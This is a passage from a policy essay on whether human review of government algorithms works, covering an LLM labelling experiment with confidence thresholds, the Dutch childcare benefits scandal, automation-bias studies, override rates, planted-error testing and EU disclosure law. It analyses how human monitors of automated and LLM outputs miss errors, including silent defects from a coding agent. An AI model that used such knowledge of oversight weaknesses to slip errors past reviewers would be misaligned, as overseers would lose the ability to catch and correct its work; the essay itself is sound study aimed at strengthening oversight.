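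The configurations were about equally accurate, at 68.2% to 70.3%, but the label for 24.3% of the questions depended on which configuration was used. When an MP asked about a women's refuge in financial crisis, five configurations classified the question under law and crime and three under social welfare.

Yorke then applied the same hypothetical rule to all eight configurations, under which a person would review any output with a confidence score below 0.99. The share sent for review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. In the default configuration, reviewers would have received 36% of the outputs, and 83.6% of the rest matched the human labels. In the configuration that reasoned step by step, they would have received about 11 of the 1,200 outputs, and only 68.7% of the rest matched. Almost every output in that configuration scored close to 1, including those that didn't match the human labels.

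Part of this gap may arise because the experiment took each score from a chosen point in the output, which may come before the final answer when the model reasons first. The test also covered only one task and one model, and no reviewers took part, so its results cannot be used to predict how many benefit cases a real agency would send for review. Still, it shows that an agency could honestly write "officials review all uncertain cases" in its documentation while almost no cases reached an official.

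Choices about testing can also change the reported accuracy. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed, the default configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0% without any label changing. Agreement did not guarantee accuracy, since all eight gave the same label on 191 questions where the human coders had chosen another. Yorke also read 37 UK and EU documents on checking AI in public services. They generally call for testing and oversight, but do not consistently call for reporting effects like these.

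### The Dutch childcare benefits

In the Netherlands, officials reviewed childcare benefit applications that a model had flagged, without knowing why it had flagged them. The state reimburses part of the cost of registered childcare, from a third for high earners to 96% for some low-income families. It pays in advance, and families who receive too much must pay back the excess. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), explains that the benefits agency focused increasingly on fighting fraud from 2011. Pressure to fight fraud grew after a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names.

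From April 2013 to November 2019, the agency, then part of the tax authority, ran a risk classification model every month on applications for childcare and housing benefit. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how it worked for childcare. The model's developers compared past applications that the authorities had classed as correct or incorrect. The model gave each new application points on several dozen risk factors and added them up. Low-scoring applications went through automatically, and officials examined those with the highest scores. One factor was Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher scores.

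The official saw none of this, so she could compare the application with the law but could not tell whether it had reached her because of an inconsistency in the form or because of the parent's nationality. The developers had designed the model to find applications likely to contain errors, but a parliamentary inquiry later found that its users had confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud.

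*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a study by the agency, reports that new applicants who were selected had to wait for their money, while selected families who had reported a change kept their old amount until an official decided. Amnesty International had earlier written, less precisely, that selection led to an immediate suspension of payments.

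Officials then asked parents to prove their entitlement, often without telling them what was missing. The authorities could reclaim everything, easily tens of thousands of euros, over a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own share of the costs. Parents whom officials had labelled as fraudsters and who owed more than €3,000 automatically received a further label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", and lost the right to pay in instalments. About 12% of the childcare applications that the model selected led to this further label.

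Some families lost their homes or broke up under the strain. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. It had promised at least €30,000 to every parent wrongly accused of fraud.

Besides the model, strict laws and a harsh recovery policy caused much of the harm, and the tax authority had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection. By the agency's count, the model selected more than 80,000 people across both benefits, about 5,500 of whom are officially recognised victims of the scandal. Officials also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

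The data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, also had trouble learning the facts. In July 2017, after a tip-off, the tax authority told the regulator that nationality was not a criterion for selecting applicants for extra checks. The director of the benefits agency corrected this answer in April 2019. If a regulator with powers to demand documents could go almost two years with a wrong answer, a caseworker had little chance of finding out alone. In July 2020 the regulator ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, because a less intrusive method would have worked. The agency abandoned the model that month.

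An analysis in April 2022 found that another indicator, the age of the applicant's citizen service number, also had a discriminatory effect, so removing nationality would not have been enough to prevent discrimination. The number's age probably had this effect because people born in the Netherlands get the number at birth, while immigrants get it when they register. The people selected were often single, on low incomes and without Dutch nationality.

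For the 2024 study, agency staff went through 600 childcare files that the model had selected and found no reference to nationality in any of them. The agency concluded that nationality had played no part in how officials handled these cases. That may be true, but the model had selected the cases before anyone opened the files, and a judge could have read all 600 without suspecting discrimination.

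### Investigating the case afresh

Defenders of human review can answer that an official who investigates the case herself does not need to understand the model. Entitlement to childcare benefit depends on the law and the facts, so if she calls the childcare centre and finds that the contract, hours and payments are in order, the claim is valid whatever score the model gave it. Similarly, a detective can follow up an anonymous tip without knowing the informant's motives. On this view, the documentation matters to independent auditors and the people who buy the system, while the caseworker needs the file, the law and enough time.

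This is persuasive when the conditions are clear and someone outside the agency can confirm the facts. The Hungarian official who had a patient's transport record corrected, for example, did not need to know how the software worked. It is much less persuasive for predictions. No investigation can establish whether a suspect will commit another crime, so an official who disagrees with a risk score can only offer her own forecast instead. The EDPS quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that people cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules, and can judge only whether its decisions seem acceptable.

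A fresh investigation also takes time. If each of the 1,140 hits in the example took two hours, the agency would need 2,280 hours, more than a year's work for one person, to find 160 frauds. At ten minutes each, it would need 190 hours. An agency that thinks nine hits in ten are right will be tempted to allow only ten minutes, since it expects the reviewer to confirm most of them.

A tip usually contains an allegation that a detective can test, but a score alone gives a caseworker nothing specific to look for. She may therefore ask the claimant to prove everything, and count a failure to reply against the claimant. The 2024 study included 100 childcare cases in which the model had selected the application and officials had stopped the benefit. In 88 of them, the parent had not fully answered the agency's letter. The law required officials to send a reminder and give the parent another chance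 to respond before stopping the benefit, but they sent a reminder in only 6 of those 88 cases. Parents objected or asked for a revision in 30 of the 100 cases and succeeded in 21.

Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of all the applications the model selected. If all those decisions were right, the model was good at finding errors. But some decisions rested on an unanswered letter, and the agency applied the rules very strictly until the end of 2019. A model trained on past corrections will also learn to select people whom officials tend to correct. The 2024 study did not reassess the cases because the rules and the available information might have changed since.

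Even perfect investigations would not have prevented all of the harm, because applicants without Dutch nationality were more likely to face the delay and paperwork, including those whose claims turned out to be in order.

Finally, the flag may influence the reviewer. The agency compared 1,200 files that the model had selected with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign that officials had treated the model's cases more harshly. Officials telephoned someone about the model's cases more often, in 140 files against 83. But the comparison cases also carried a high-risk label, either because the benefit was large or because an earlier official had marked them, and the housing benefit group was unsuitable for comparison. The study therefore cannot show how officials would have treated the same families without a label.

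The one difference it found was that officials more often marked a family for special treatment after reviewing a childcare case that the model had selected, in 233 of 600 files against 186 of 600. The guidelines left officials to decide when to use the mark. Once a family was marked, every change it reported went straight to manual review, whatever score the model gave it.

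## Do reviewers catch errors?

The Dutch agency compared files years after officials had decided them, and it did not establish which decisions were right. Experimenters can learn more because they know in advance which of the outputs they give reviewers are wrong. In most of these tests, people miss a large share of the wrong outputs. The exceptions suggest what reviewers need in order to catch more of them.

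### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen require that an official keep discretion, including the documents on Allegheny County's child-welfare score and on the risk scores that American criminal courts use. The other seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines "meaningful" precisely, but their requirements resemble those in the EU guidelines on Article 22, and they also say that reviewers should understand how the algorithm works.

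The first of two flaws Green found in these policies is that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. They tend to defer to automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, and when they override it, they often do so in the wrong cases. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

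The second flaw is that the policies legitimise bad tools. An agency can promote an algorithm as more accurate than its staff and then defend it by pointing out that the staff check its output. If something goes wrong, the employee at the end of the process takes the blame. Police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

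The second finding depends on the first, because a policy that made reviewers effective would be a reasonable ground for using an imperfect tool. Green surveyed the policies systematically but was less systematic about the experiments, citing them without counting the studies for and against. Many of the experiments also tested members of the public rather than officials. More recent research has filled part of that gap.

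### Risk scores, stereotypes and discrimination

Two of the experiments behind Green's conclusion were Green's own. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked people recruited on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to predict criminal defendants' behaviour with the help of a risk score. Participants were 36.4% more likely to go above the score for Black defendants than for white ones, and 21.5% less likely to go below it. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) ran a second set of experiments, testing people's behaviour against standards that included accuracy and reliability. The score made predictions more accurate on average, but people were usually wrong about when to depart from it.

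Officials might behave differently from online workers. In *Human–AI interactions in public sector decision making* (2023), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this with three experiments in the Netherlands. They told some participants that a prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more readily than the expert in any of the experiments. In the second experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the group of the person being assessed. This pattern did not appear in the third, which involved 1,345 civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the then-recent childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness may fade.

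For the European Commission's Joint Research Centre study *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in summer 2023. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much borrowed money to repay. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

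About a third of the professionals decided without AI advice. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, favouring men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told the last group that relying on this system might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade. These reviewers therefore knew far more about the software than the Dutch officials who handled flagged childcare claims.

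The professionals were nevertheless as likely to follow the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as the fair one. Professionals who worked alone had somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic one. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

The professionals often rejected the AI's advice. Even when it graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The discrimination still affected their choices, but a regulator who looked only at how often they disagreed with the AI would have thought they were reviewing it very actively.

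EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded in its summary of the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. But Gaudeul and colleagues did not find that the software amplified people's prejudices. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices about as much with either AI as with none. Some earlier studies had reported stronger selective adherence, although the choices in this study were artificial and involved only a few euros.

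### Reviewing what language models write

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly tested people who check the output of large language models. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the test closest to benefits administration, which involved 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles. They help people apply for SNAP, the US food assistance programme, but do not decide the applications. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. Of the caseworkers, 31 answered alone and 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to every question. The researchers wrote the right and wrong suggestions in advance so that they could set the chatbot's accuracy between 53% and 100%.

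The caseworkers who answered without a chatbot got 49% right. A chatbot that was right at least 96% of the time raised this to 76%, and even one that was right only 53% to 73% of the time raised it to 57%. These averages alone would give an agency good reason to buy the software.

The picture changes for the 35 questions that some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion.

| Caseworkers' accuracy | All 35 questions | Easy questions only |
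|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 38% | 75% |
| Right suggestion | 73% | 85% |
| Wrong suggestion | 18.5% | 30% |

When the chatbot suggested a wrong answer, caseworkers answered correctly less than one time in five. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer without help. Caseworkers also ignored good advice, answering only 65% of the hard questions correctly even when the chatbot was always right.

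Both mistakes probably happened because the caseworkers could not tell how accurate the chatbot was. Their estimates of its accuracy had almost no relationship to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They reported following about 70% of its suggestions, and their agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Caseworkers with a chatbot did not rush either, taking a median of about 37 seconds per question, compared with 38 for those without one.

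Gosciak and colleagues asked participants not to use outside help, whereas real caseworkers could look up the rule. They also chose difficult questions, only half of which resembled everyday cases, and 37% of participants failed an attention check. These conditions may exaggerate the harm. But a busy office has inattentive reviewers too, and an official who looks up every rule again saves little time.

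Experts in another field did better at noticing errors than at correcting them. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a system in which language models rate videos of teaching. The researchers planted errors in its ratings and asked experts to check the ratings. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, but they changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of those without one. Similarly, an official who doubts a score but signs the decision anyway does not protect the claimant from the error.

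In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), a study of AI-generated product advertisements, five reviewers accepted 75% of the faults that an AI judge reported in how the product looked. When people labelled the advertisements without seeing the AI judge's findings, they confirmed only 46% of the reported faults. The gap suggests that seeing a finding made people more likely to agree with it. The gap is an imprecise measure of this effect, because two reviewers who worked without the AI judge differed widely in how many faults they marked.

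Some errors are also much easier to notice than others. In an experiment on AI-written programs, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) distinguishes visible failures, which produce some external sign that the program is wrong, from silent ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident while missing silent defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal the particular fault. Errors in benefit decisions are mostly silent. A refusal letter based on an outdated address looks the same as one sent to someone who is not entitled.

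Reviewers' opinion of a system is a poor guide to whether it helps. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial on real past cases, in which Colorado officials who decide unemployment claims used a language model to draft follow-up questions to claimants and employers. The officials rated the model highly, and their questions were substantially better than those in old files. But the trial found no gain in quality or speed over colleagues who did the same exercise without the model. The model may have made officials more consistent with one another. Without the control group, Colorado would presumably have credited the model with an improvement that had another cause, perhaps that officials had time to concentrate.

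### Where reviewers did better

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines their decisions during a period when a technical fault fed wrong data into the county's scoring tool, making some scores too high or too low. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

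Green acknowledges that Allegheny County's staff overrode many algorithmic errors, but cites other evidence that algorithmic mistakes make experts' judgements worse. The Allegheny study deserves considerable weight because it observed officials doing their real job, unaware that anyone would test them. However, it measured errors against the corrected score, which is itself only a prediction. A screener who rejected a faulty score and agreed with the corrected one may still have been wrong about the child.

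Besides seeing the score, the screeners knew what the caller had alleged and could consult records on the family, so a very low score for an alarming report would have looked strange. The faulty scores also differed from the tool's usual scores, and experienced staff might notice this more easily than a mistake the tool had always made.

Research on bail gives another reason not to assume that reviewers generally make worse decisions than the software. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes the first field experiment of its kind, in which a judge received risk scores in randomly selected cases, along with a recommendation to release the defendant on either a signed promise or cash bail. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, but that following the tool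 alone would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made, with or without its help.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it reviewed and none in four. Five of the nine had used Mechanical Turk workers, who had no stake in the task and had an incentive to finish quickly. When experts did their usual kind of work, the evidence for bias was much weaker or absent. The survey suggests that many earlier experiments overstated the problem because participants had little reason to check anything.

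Expertise does not always protect reviewers from being misled by a system's errors. The EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. Wrong suggestions significantly reduced the accuracy of both beginners and experienced radiologists. The caseworkers in Los Angeles were also professionals, with an average of four years' experience.

Reviewers may catch more errors when they have their own evidence about the case, which would explain most of these results. Allegheny's screeners and the judge had such evidence, while the caseworkers had only a question, their memory and the chatbot's answer. The radiologists are evidence against this explanation, since they could see the mammogram, and no study has tested it across government offices.

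### What an override rate shows

Agencies seldom run experiments on their reviewers, but many could count how often reviewers change a system's output. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups entitled to different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but AlgorithmWatch, a research organisation in Berlin, reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. In Spain, an external audit found that police followed VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Press reports in 2021 put the override rate for RisCanvi, which assesses prisoners in Catalonia, at 3.2%.

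These figures look like automation bias, and other evidence suggests that review in Poland was weak. The EDPS reports that advisers had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidance on when to change a result. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above. The Polish rate may therefore reflect advisers' limited authority as much as their beliefs. For VioGén and RisCanvi, the rates alone prove very little.

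Suppose that reviewers change 5% of a system's outputs, as they may do with VioGén. Two very different situations would produce this figure.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Good tool, perfect reviewer | Poor tool, weak reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 300 |
| Share of them the reviewer catches | All | One in six |
| Outputs changed | 50 | 50 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors that remain | 0 | 250 |

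In a third, even worse case, the good tool could make 50 errors and the reviewer could miss them all while wrongly changing 50 correct outputs. The override rate would again be 5%, but the number of errors would double to 100.

Requiring reviewers to change at least 10% of outputs would not solve this. If a tool were wrong less than 10% of the time, reviewers could meet the quota only by changing some correct results. Green also objects to policies that treat frequent disagreement as proof of meaningful review. High rates of disagreement are just as ambiguous. Officers who screen air passengers, for example, reject five in six hits.

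*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, recommends comparing how often reviewers override a system with its measured error rate, since someone who never overrides a system known to make mistakes is not reviewing it. An agency can measure the error rate by having skilled staff investigate a random sample of cases from scratch. The comparison can reveal a reviewer who overrides too few decisions, but equal rates do not prove that the reviewer overrode the right ones.

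### Planting known errors

A more direct method is to slip known errors into the reviewer's normal work. Suppose an agency takes 60 closed cases in which it is certain of the right answer, changes the software's output to a wrong one, and puts the cases back into the queue. The perfect reviewer in the table will catch all 60 and the weak one about 10. A test this small gives only a rough estimate, since 10 out of 60 is compatible with a true catch rate of about 9% to 28%, but the test easily separates these two reviewers.

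Airports already test baggage screeners with planted threats. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons or other threats into X-ray images of baggage at unpredictable moments. Screeners learn at once whether they caught or missed the item. A welfare agency that planted test cases would also have to remove them before they affected a real claimant.

The test should also include outputs that are known to be right. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer has to distinguish signs of a problem from everything else. Someone who objects to every output would catch every planted error but be useless as a reviewer. An agency therefore needs two numbers: the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers change, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of right outputs that they change. The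 override rate combines them:

override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false alarm rate

Once the agency has measured reviewers' catch and false alarm rates, it can estimate the tool's error rate from how often they change its outputs. If reviewers change 5% of all outputs, catch one planted error in six and never change a correct output, the tool must be wrong in about 30% of cases. This calculation assumes that reviewers catch real errors as often as planted ones.

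Adding a reviewer to an accurate system can make it less accurate, because false alarms introduce new errors. Suppose that benefits officials object to 44% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, the rates in *EduPanel*, and that every objection reverses the result. With a tool that makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, they would correct 22 errors but introduce 95, leaving 123. With a tool that makes 300 errors, they would correct 132 and introduce 70, leaving 238. At these rates, review reduces the number of errors only if the tool is wrong in more than about 18.5% of cases. Real officials would investigate before they reversed anything, so they should do better than this.

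Planners often have to assume what share of errors reviewers will correct. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates software that flags possible mistakes in American food benefits before payment. It assumes that human review corrects 80% of the real errors reviewed. If the true rate were 44%, the same reviews would correct 45% fewer errors. A state could use planted errors to measure the rate before relying on the projected savings.

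Planted errors can show only whether reviewers catch the kinds of error the agency has thought of. The Dutch agency could have tested whether officials noticed a wrong income, but nothing in a file would have shown them that the model had selected it partly because of nationality. A test with many planted errors can also overstate how many real ones reviewers catch. Reviewers may look harder when they expect frequent tests, and the EDPS notes that vigilance declines when obvious failures are rare.

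### The EDPS list of false assumptions

In September 2025 the EDPS published a list of assumptions about human oversight that it considers wrong or misleading. They are:

- about the software: it will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, and it will pass unusual cases to a person;
- about people and software together: automation does not influence human judgement; a decision is not automated if a human supervises it; reviewers have real authority; a person and a machine together do better than either alone; reviewers have workable means of overriding the system; explanations improve oversight; and oversight can make up for a defective system;
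- about reviewers: they know what to do, they are able to do it, and their intentions fit the role.

The list goes further than Green's article by covering the organisation around the reviewer. In the Basque Country, for example, police and later judges used a tool that predicts severe violence by a partner, but they often lacked the training to interpret its scores. In 2020 England's exam regulator used an algorithm that gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. People without the necessary training or power could not have corrected these systems, however carefully they reviewed them.

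The EDPS mostly supports its points with cases that went wrong. These show that an assumption can fail, but not how often. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), a source for the EDPS's conditions of effective oversight, also points to cases in which operators identified errors by automated systems.

### Which remedies have worked

Training modestly reduces automation bias. The EDPS cites research in which people who experienced a system's failures during training showed less of this bias afterwards. This supports training reviewers with real examples of wrong outputs instead of a general warning that machines make mistakes. But Green found that the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

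Direct evidence on the effect of time is scarcer. The EDPS cites a 2017 study by Cummings, which reports that time pressure can worsen automation bias in aviation and similar work. The same is probably true of an official with ten minutes per case. But more time will help only if the reviewer can use it to find something out. The caseworkers with a chatbot spent as long on each question as those without one and still adopted its mistakes.

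A more promising remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the output. Green cites experiments, including one of those with Chen, in which asking people for a preliminary decision improved their use of an algorithm. An agency can also compare each reviewer's first decision with the final one to see who changed their decision after seeing the output. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends recording both decisions.

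Reviewers who decide before seeing the software's suggestion have to do the whole task by hand, which removes much of the reason for buying the software. An agency could limit this to a sample or to its most serious decisions. Deciding first also helps only as much as the reviewer's own judgement allows. Caseworkers in Los Angeles who had no suggestion got only 38% of the questions in the table right, compared with 18.5% for those shown wrong suggestions. If seeing the wrong suggestions afterwards changed none of their answers, deciding first would roughly double accuracy on these questions, but most answers would still be wrong.

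Explanations have the most mixed record. Policies often require them so that reviewers can recognise a bad output, but in several of the experiments that Green reviews, explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. In one study, more transparency about a model made people worse at detecting its errors. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose worse antidepressant treatments when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment saw an explanation with every grade and were still influenced by the discriminatory AI.

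Later studies found explanations more helpful under certain conditions. According to the EDPS, Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce overreliance, and that people value them most when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and they have something to gain from being right. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment on parole decisions in which explanations about fairness made people's decisions fairer. Reviewers usually get a different kind of explanation, which covers why the software gave one person a particular score. That kind probably helps a caseworker only if it includes a fact she can check.

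## The reasons and disclosure owed to citizens and courts

Claimants and the judges who hear their appeals need a fact they can check as much as caseworkers do. The rules that entitle them to it depend partly on whether an official signed the decision. Under the GDPR, people have the clearest right to learn the logic of a decision when no official took part in it, so an agency that adds a reviewer may owe the claimant less. Other duties apply whether or not an official took part, including the general duty to give reasons, disclosure laws in France and Italy, and a new right in the AI Act.

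### Reasons and an effective remedy

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the EU's institutions to hear people before acting against them, let them see their file and give reasons for decisions. The article doesn't bind national authorities, but the Court of Justice treats the duty to give reasons as a general principle that they must also follow when they apply EU law. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before a court. The Court of Justice has long inferred from it that people must be able to find out why an authority decided against them, because otherwise they cannot judge whether to sue and a court cannot review the decision. A decision about a purely national benefit may fall outside both articles, in which case the claimant depends on national law.

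A reason connects a fact and a rule to the result. "Your household's income of €23,000 exceeds the limit of €21,000" is a reason, because the claimant can dispute either figure. "An official reviewed your application" only describes the procedure, and would be true whether the refusal was correct or mistaken.

Two Dutch visa cases from November 2020 suggest that an official's signature is a poor substitute for reasons. The Netherlands had refused the visas because other member states objected, and its standard form did not explain the objections. The Court of Justice held that such a refusal must identify the objecting state, the specific ground for its objection and, where appropriate, the essence of its reasons. The cases did not involve software, but the Dutch officials had signed a conclusion that someone else had reached, much as a caseworker does when refusing a claim because of a score.

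The duty to give reasons covers the final decision but not necessarily the choice of whom to investigate. An official who finds a missing signature in a flagged claim can truthfully give that as the reason for refusing it. The refusal letter need not mention that the software flagged the claim partly because of the claimant's nationality, as the Dutch childcare model did.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: explaining a score

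*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, began when a phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman called CK in the court papers. It refused because the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company sued, citing trade secrecy, and lost in 2019, but it gave her no further information. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that she already had enough information.

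CK had a score and a statement that the company had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The score indicated very good credit, so it contradicted the refusal it was supposed to explain.

Vienna's administrative court appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose to CK. The expert listed the personal data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

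On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice held that the GDPR's "meaningful information about the logic involved" gives people a right to an explanation. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data to reach the result, and she must be able to understand which of her data it used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company must explain even a complicated system. The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. CK might learn, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of one.

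If the score the company gave the operator differed from the one it gave CK, the company must also explain why.

Austrian law had generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a business secret. The Court rejected that rule because EU law requires the interests to be weighed in each case. A company that wants to keep information secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs those interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to information about other people, such as the scores on the expert's list.

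The Court gave CK less than the expert had proposed. She can demand an explanation, but the Court did not give her the formula or the other scores to test it with. The Viennese judges saw clear signs that the company's first explanation was false. If the next one is false but more plausible, CK will have to rely on a judge or regulator to notice.

### What carries over from a credit check to a public body

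The GDPR binds benefits agencies as well as companies, and much of the ruling therefore applies directly to these agencies. An agency that automates a decision cannot just give the claimant a formula, or refuse to explain the decision because its model is too complicated. If it bought the model, it also cannot refuse simply because the supplier considers the model confidential.

The right to an explanation depends on the decision being automated within the meaning of Article 22. If an official signed the decision, the claimant would first have to show, as in SCHUFA, that the score determined the outcome, before anyone had told her how the official used it. The GDPR also allows a state, unlike a credit company, to pass laws restricting its own duty to give access. The restrictions must be necessary and proportionate, and must protect important public interests, which include taxation and social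 security.

In other respects, a public body owes more than a private company. A phone company may turn a customer down for any lawful reason, so an explanation can do little more than identify the data that lowered her score. A benefits agency has to apply a statute, so a claimant also needs to know which condition she failed. Public bodies also have a weaker claim to trade secrecy. EU law defines a trade secret as information that has commercial value *because* it is secret, and a ministry that writes a program to apply its own regulations has no competitors.

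### Italy: disclosure as well as a human

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, developed its principles in cases about schoolteachers. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used a computer program to assign teachers to posts across the country. It sent some teachers far from home, apparently without regard to their stated preferences.

In April 2019 the Council of State held that the program's instructions were a legal rule written in mathematical form. People therefore had to be able to know the rule, including who had designed it, how it reached its results and which data it used, and judges had to be able to review it fully. Nobody could work out how the program had distributed the posts, and the court held that this invalidated the procedure. The teachers did not have to find the mistake in the code.

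In December 2019 the court set out three principles:

- people must be able to know that an authority is using an automated process and to understand its logic;
- the algorithm must not be the only basis for the decision, so a human must be able to check, confirm or reject the result;
- the algorithm must not discriminate.

Under these principles, an Italian agency owes both human review and disclosure, so it cannot offer review as a substitute for disclosure. The Council of State was also stricter about trade secrets than the Court of Justice later was. It reasoned that companies that supply tools for exercising public power accept the transparency that comes with that power.

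Italy's Law No. 132 of 2025 on artificial intelligence, which has applied since 10 October 2025, follows a similar approach. Article 14 requires public authorities to ensure that people can learn how an AI system works and trace its use. AI may only support a decision, and the person who makes the decision remains solely responsible for it. The law requires authorities to train their staff but does not specify what an official must examine before signing. This sole responsibility could worsen the blame-shifting that Green described if the official cannot see how the system reached its output.

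### French disclosure duties and Article 86 of the AI Act

France has had detailed disclosure rules since a 2016 law on digital government. When an authority bases an individual decision on an algorithm, it must say so in the decision. Anyone affected can then ask how and to what extent the algorithm contributed, which data it processed and where they came from, how it weighted each factor in their case, and which operations it carried out. These duties apply even if an official made the decision. If the decision was fully automated, omitting the notice makes it void. Larger authorities must also publish the main rules of the algorithms they use for individual decisions.

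This is close to what CK's expert wanted, except for the comparison with other people's scores. The rules are much weaker for fraud detection, since authorities may withhold information if releasing it would hamper the search for offences. It is also debatable whether an agency takes a "decision" about someone by selecting her file for a check.

Article 86 of the AI Act will give people across the EU a right to an explanation even when an official is involved in the decision. The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

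The article lets a deployer describe the system's role ("the model ranked your claim as high-risk and an official then examined it") without explaining why the model ranked the claim that way, and the deployer may not know why. EU and national law can make exceptions to the right. It probably does not cover programs like BOSCO, and claimants probably cannot use it until the postponed high-risk rules start in December 2027.

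### Source code: BOSCO and the French benefits score

Civio obtained its ruling on BOSCO under Spain's transparency law, which anyone can use, so the foundation did not need to represent a refused applicant. The government had cited intellectual property as well as security to oppose disclosure. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) called this an excuse for hiding how programs decide on people's rights.

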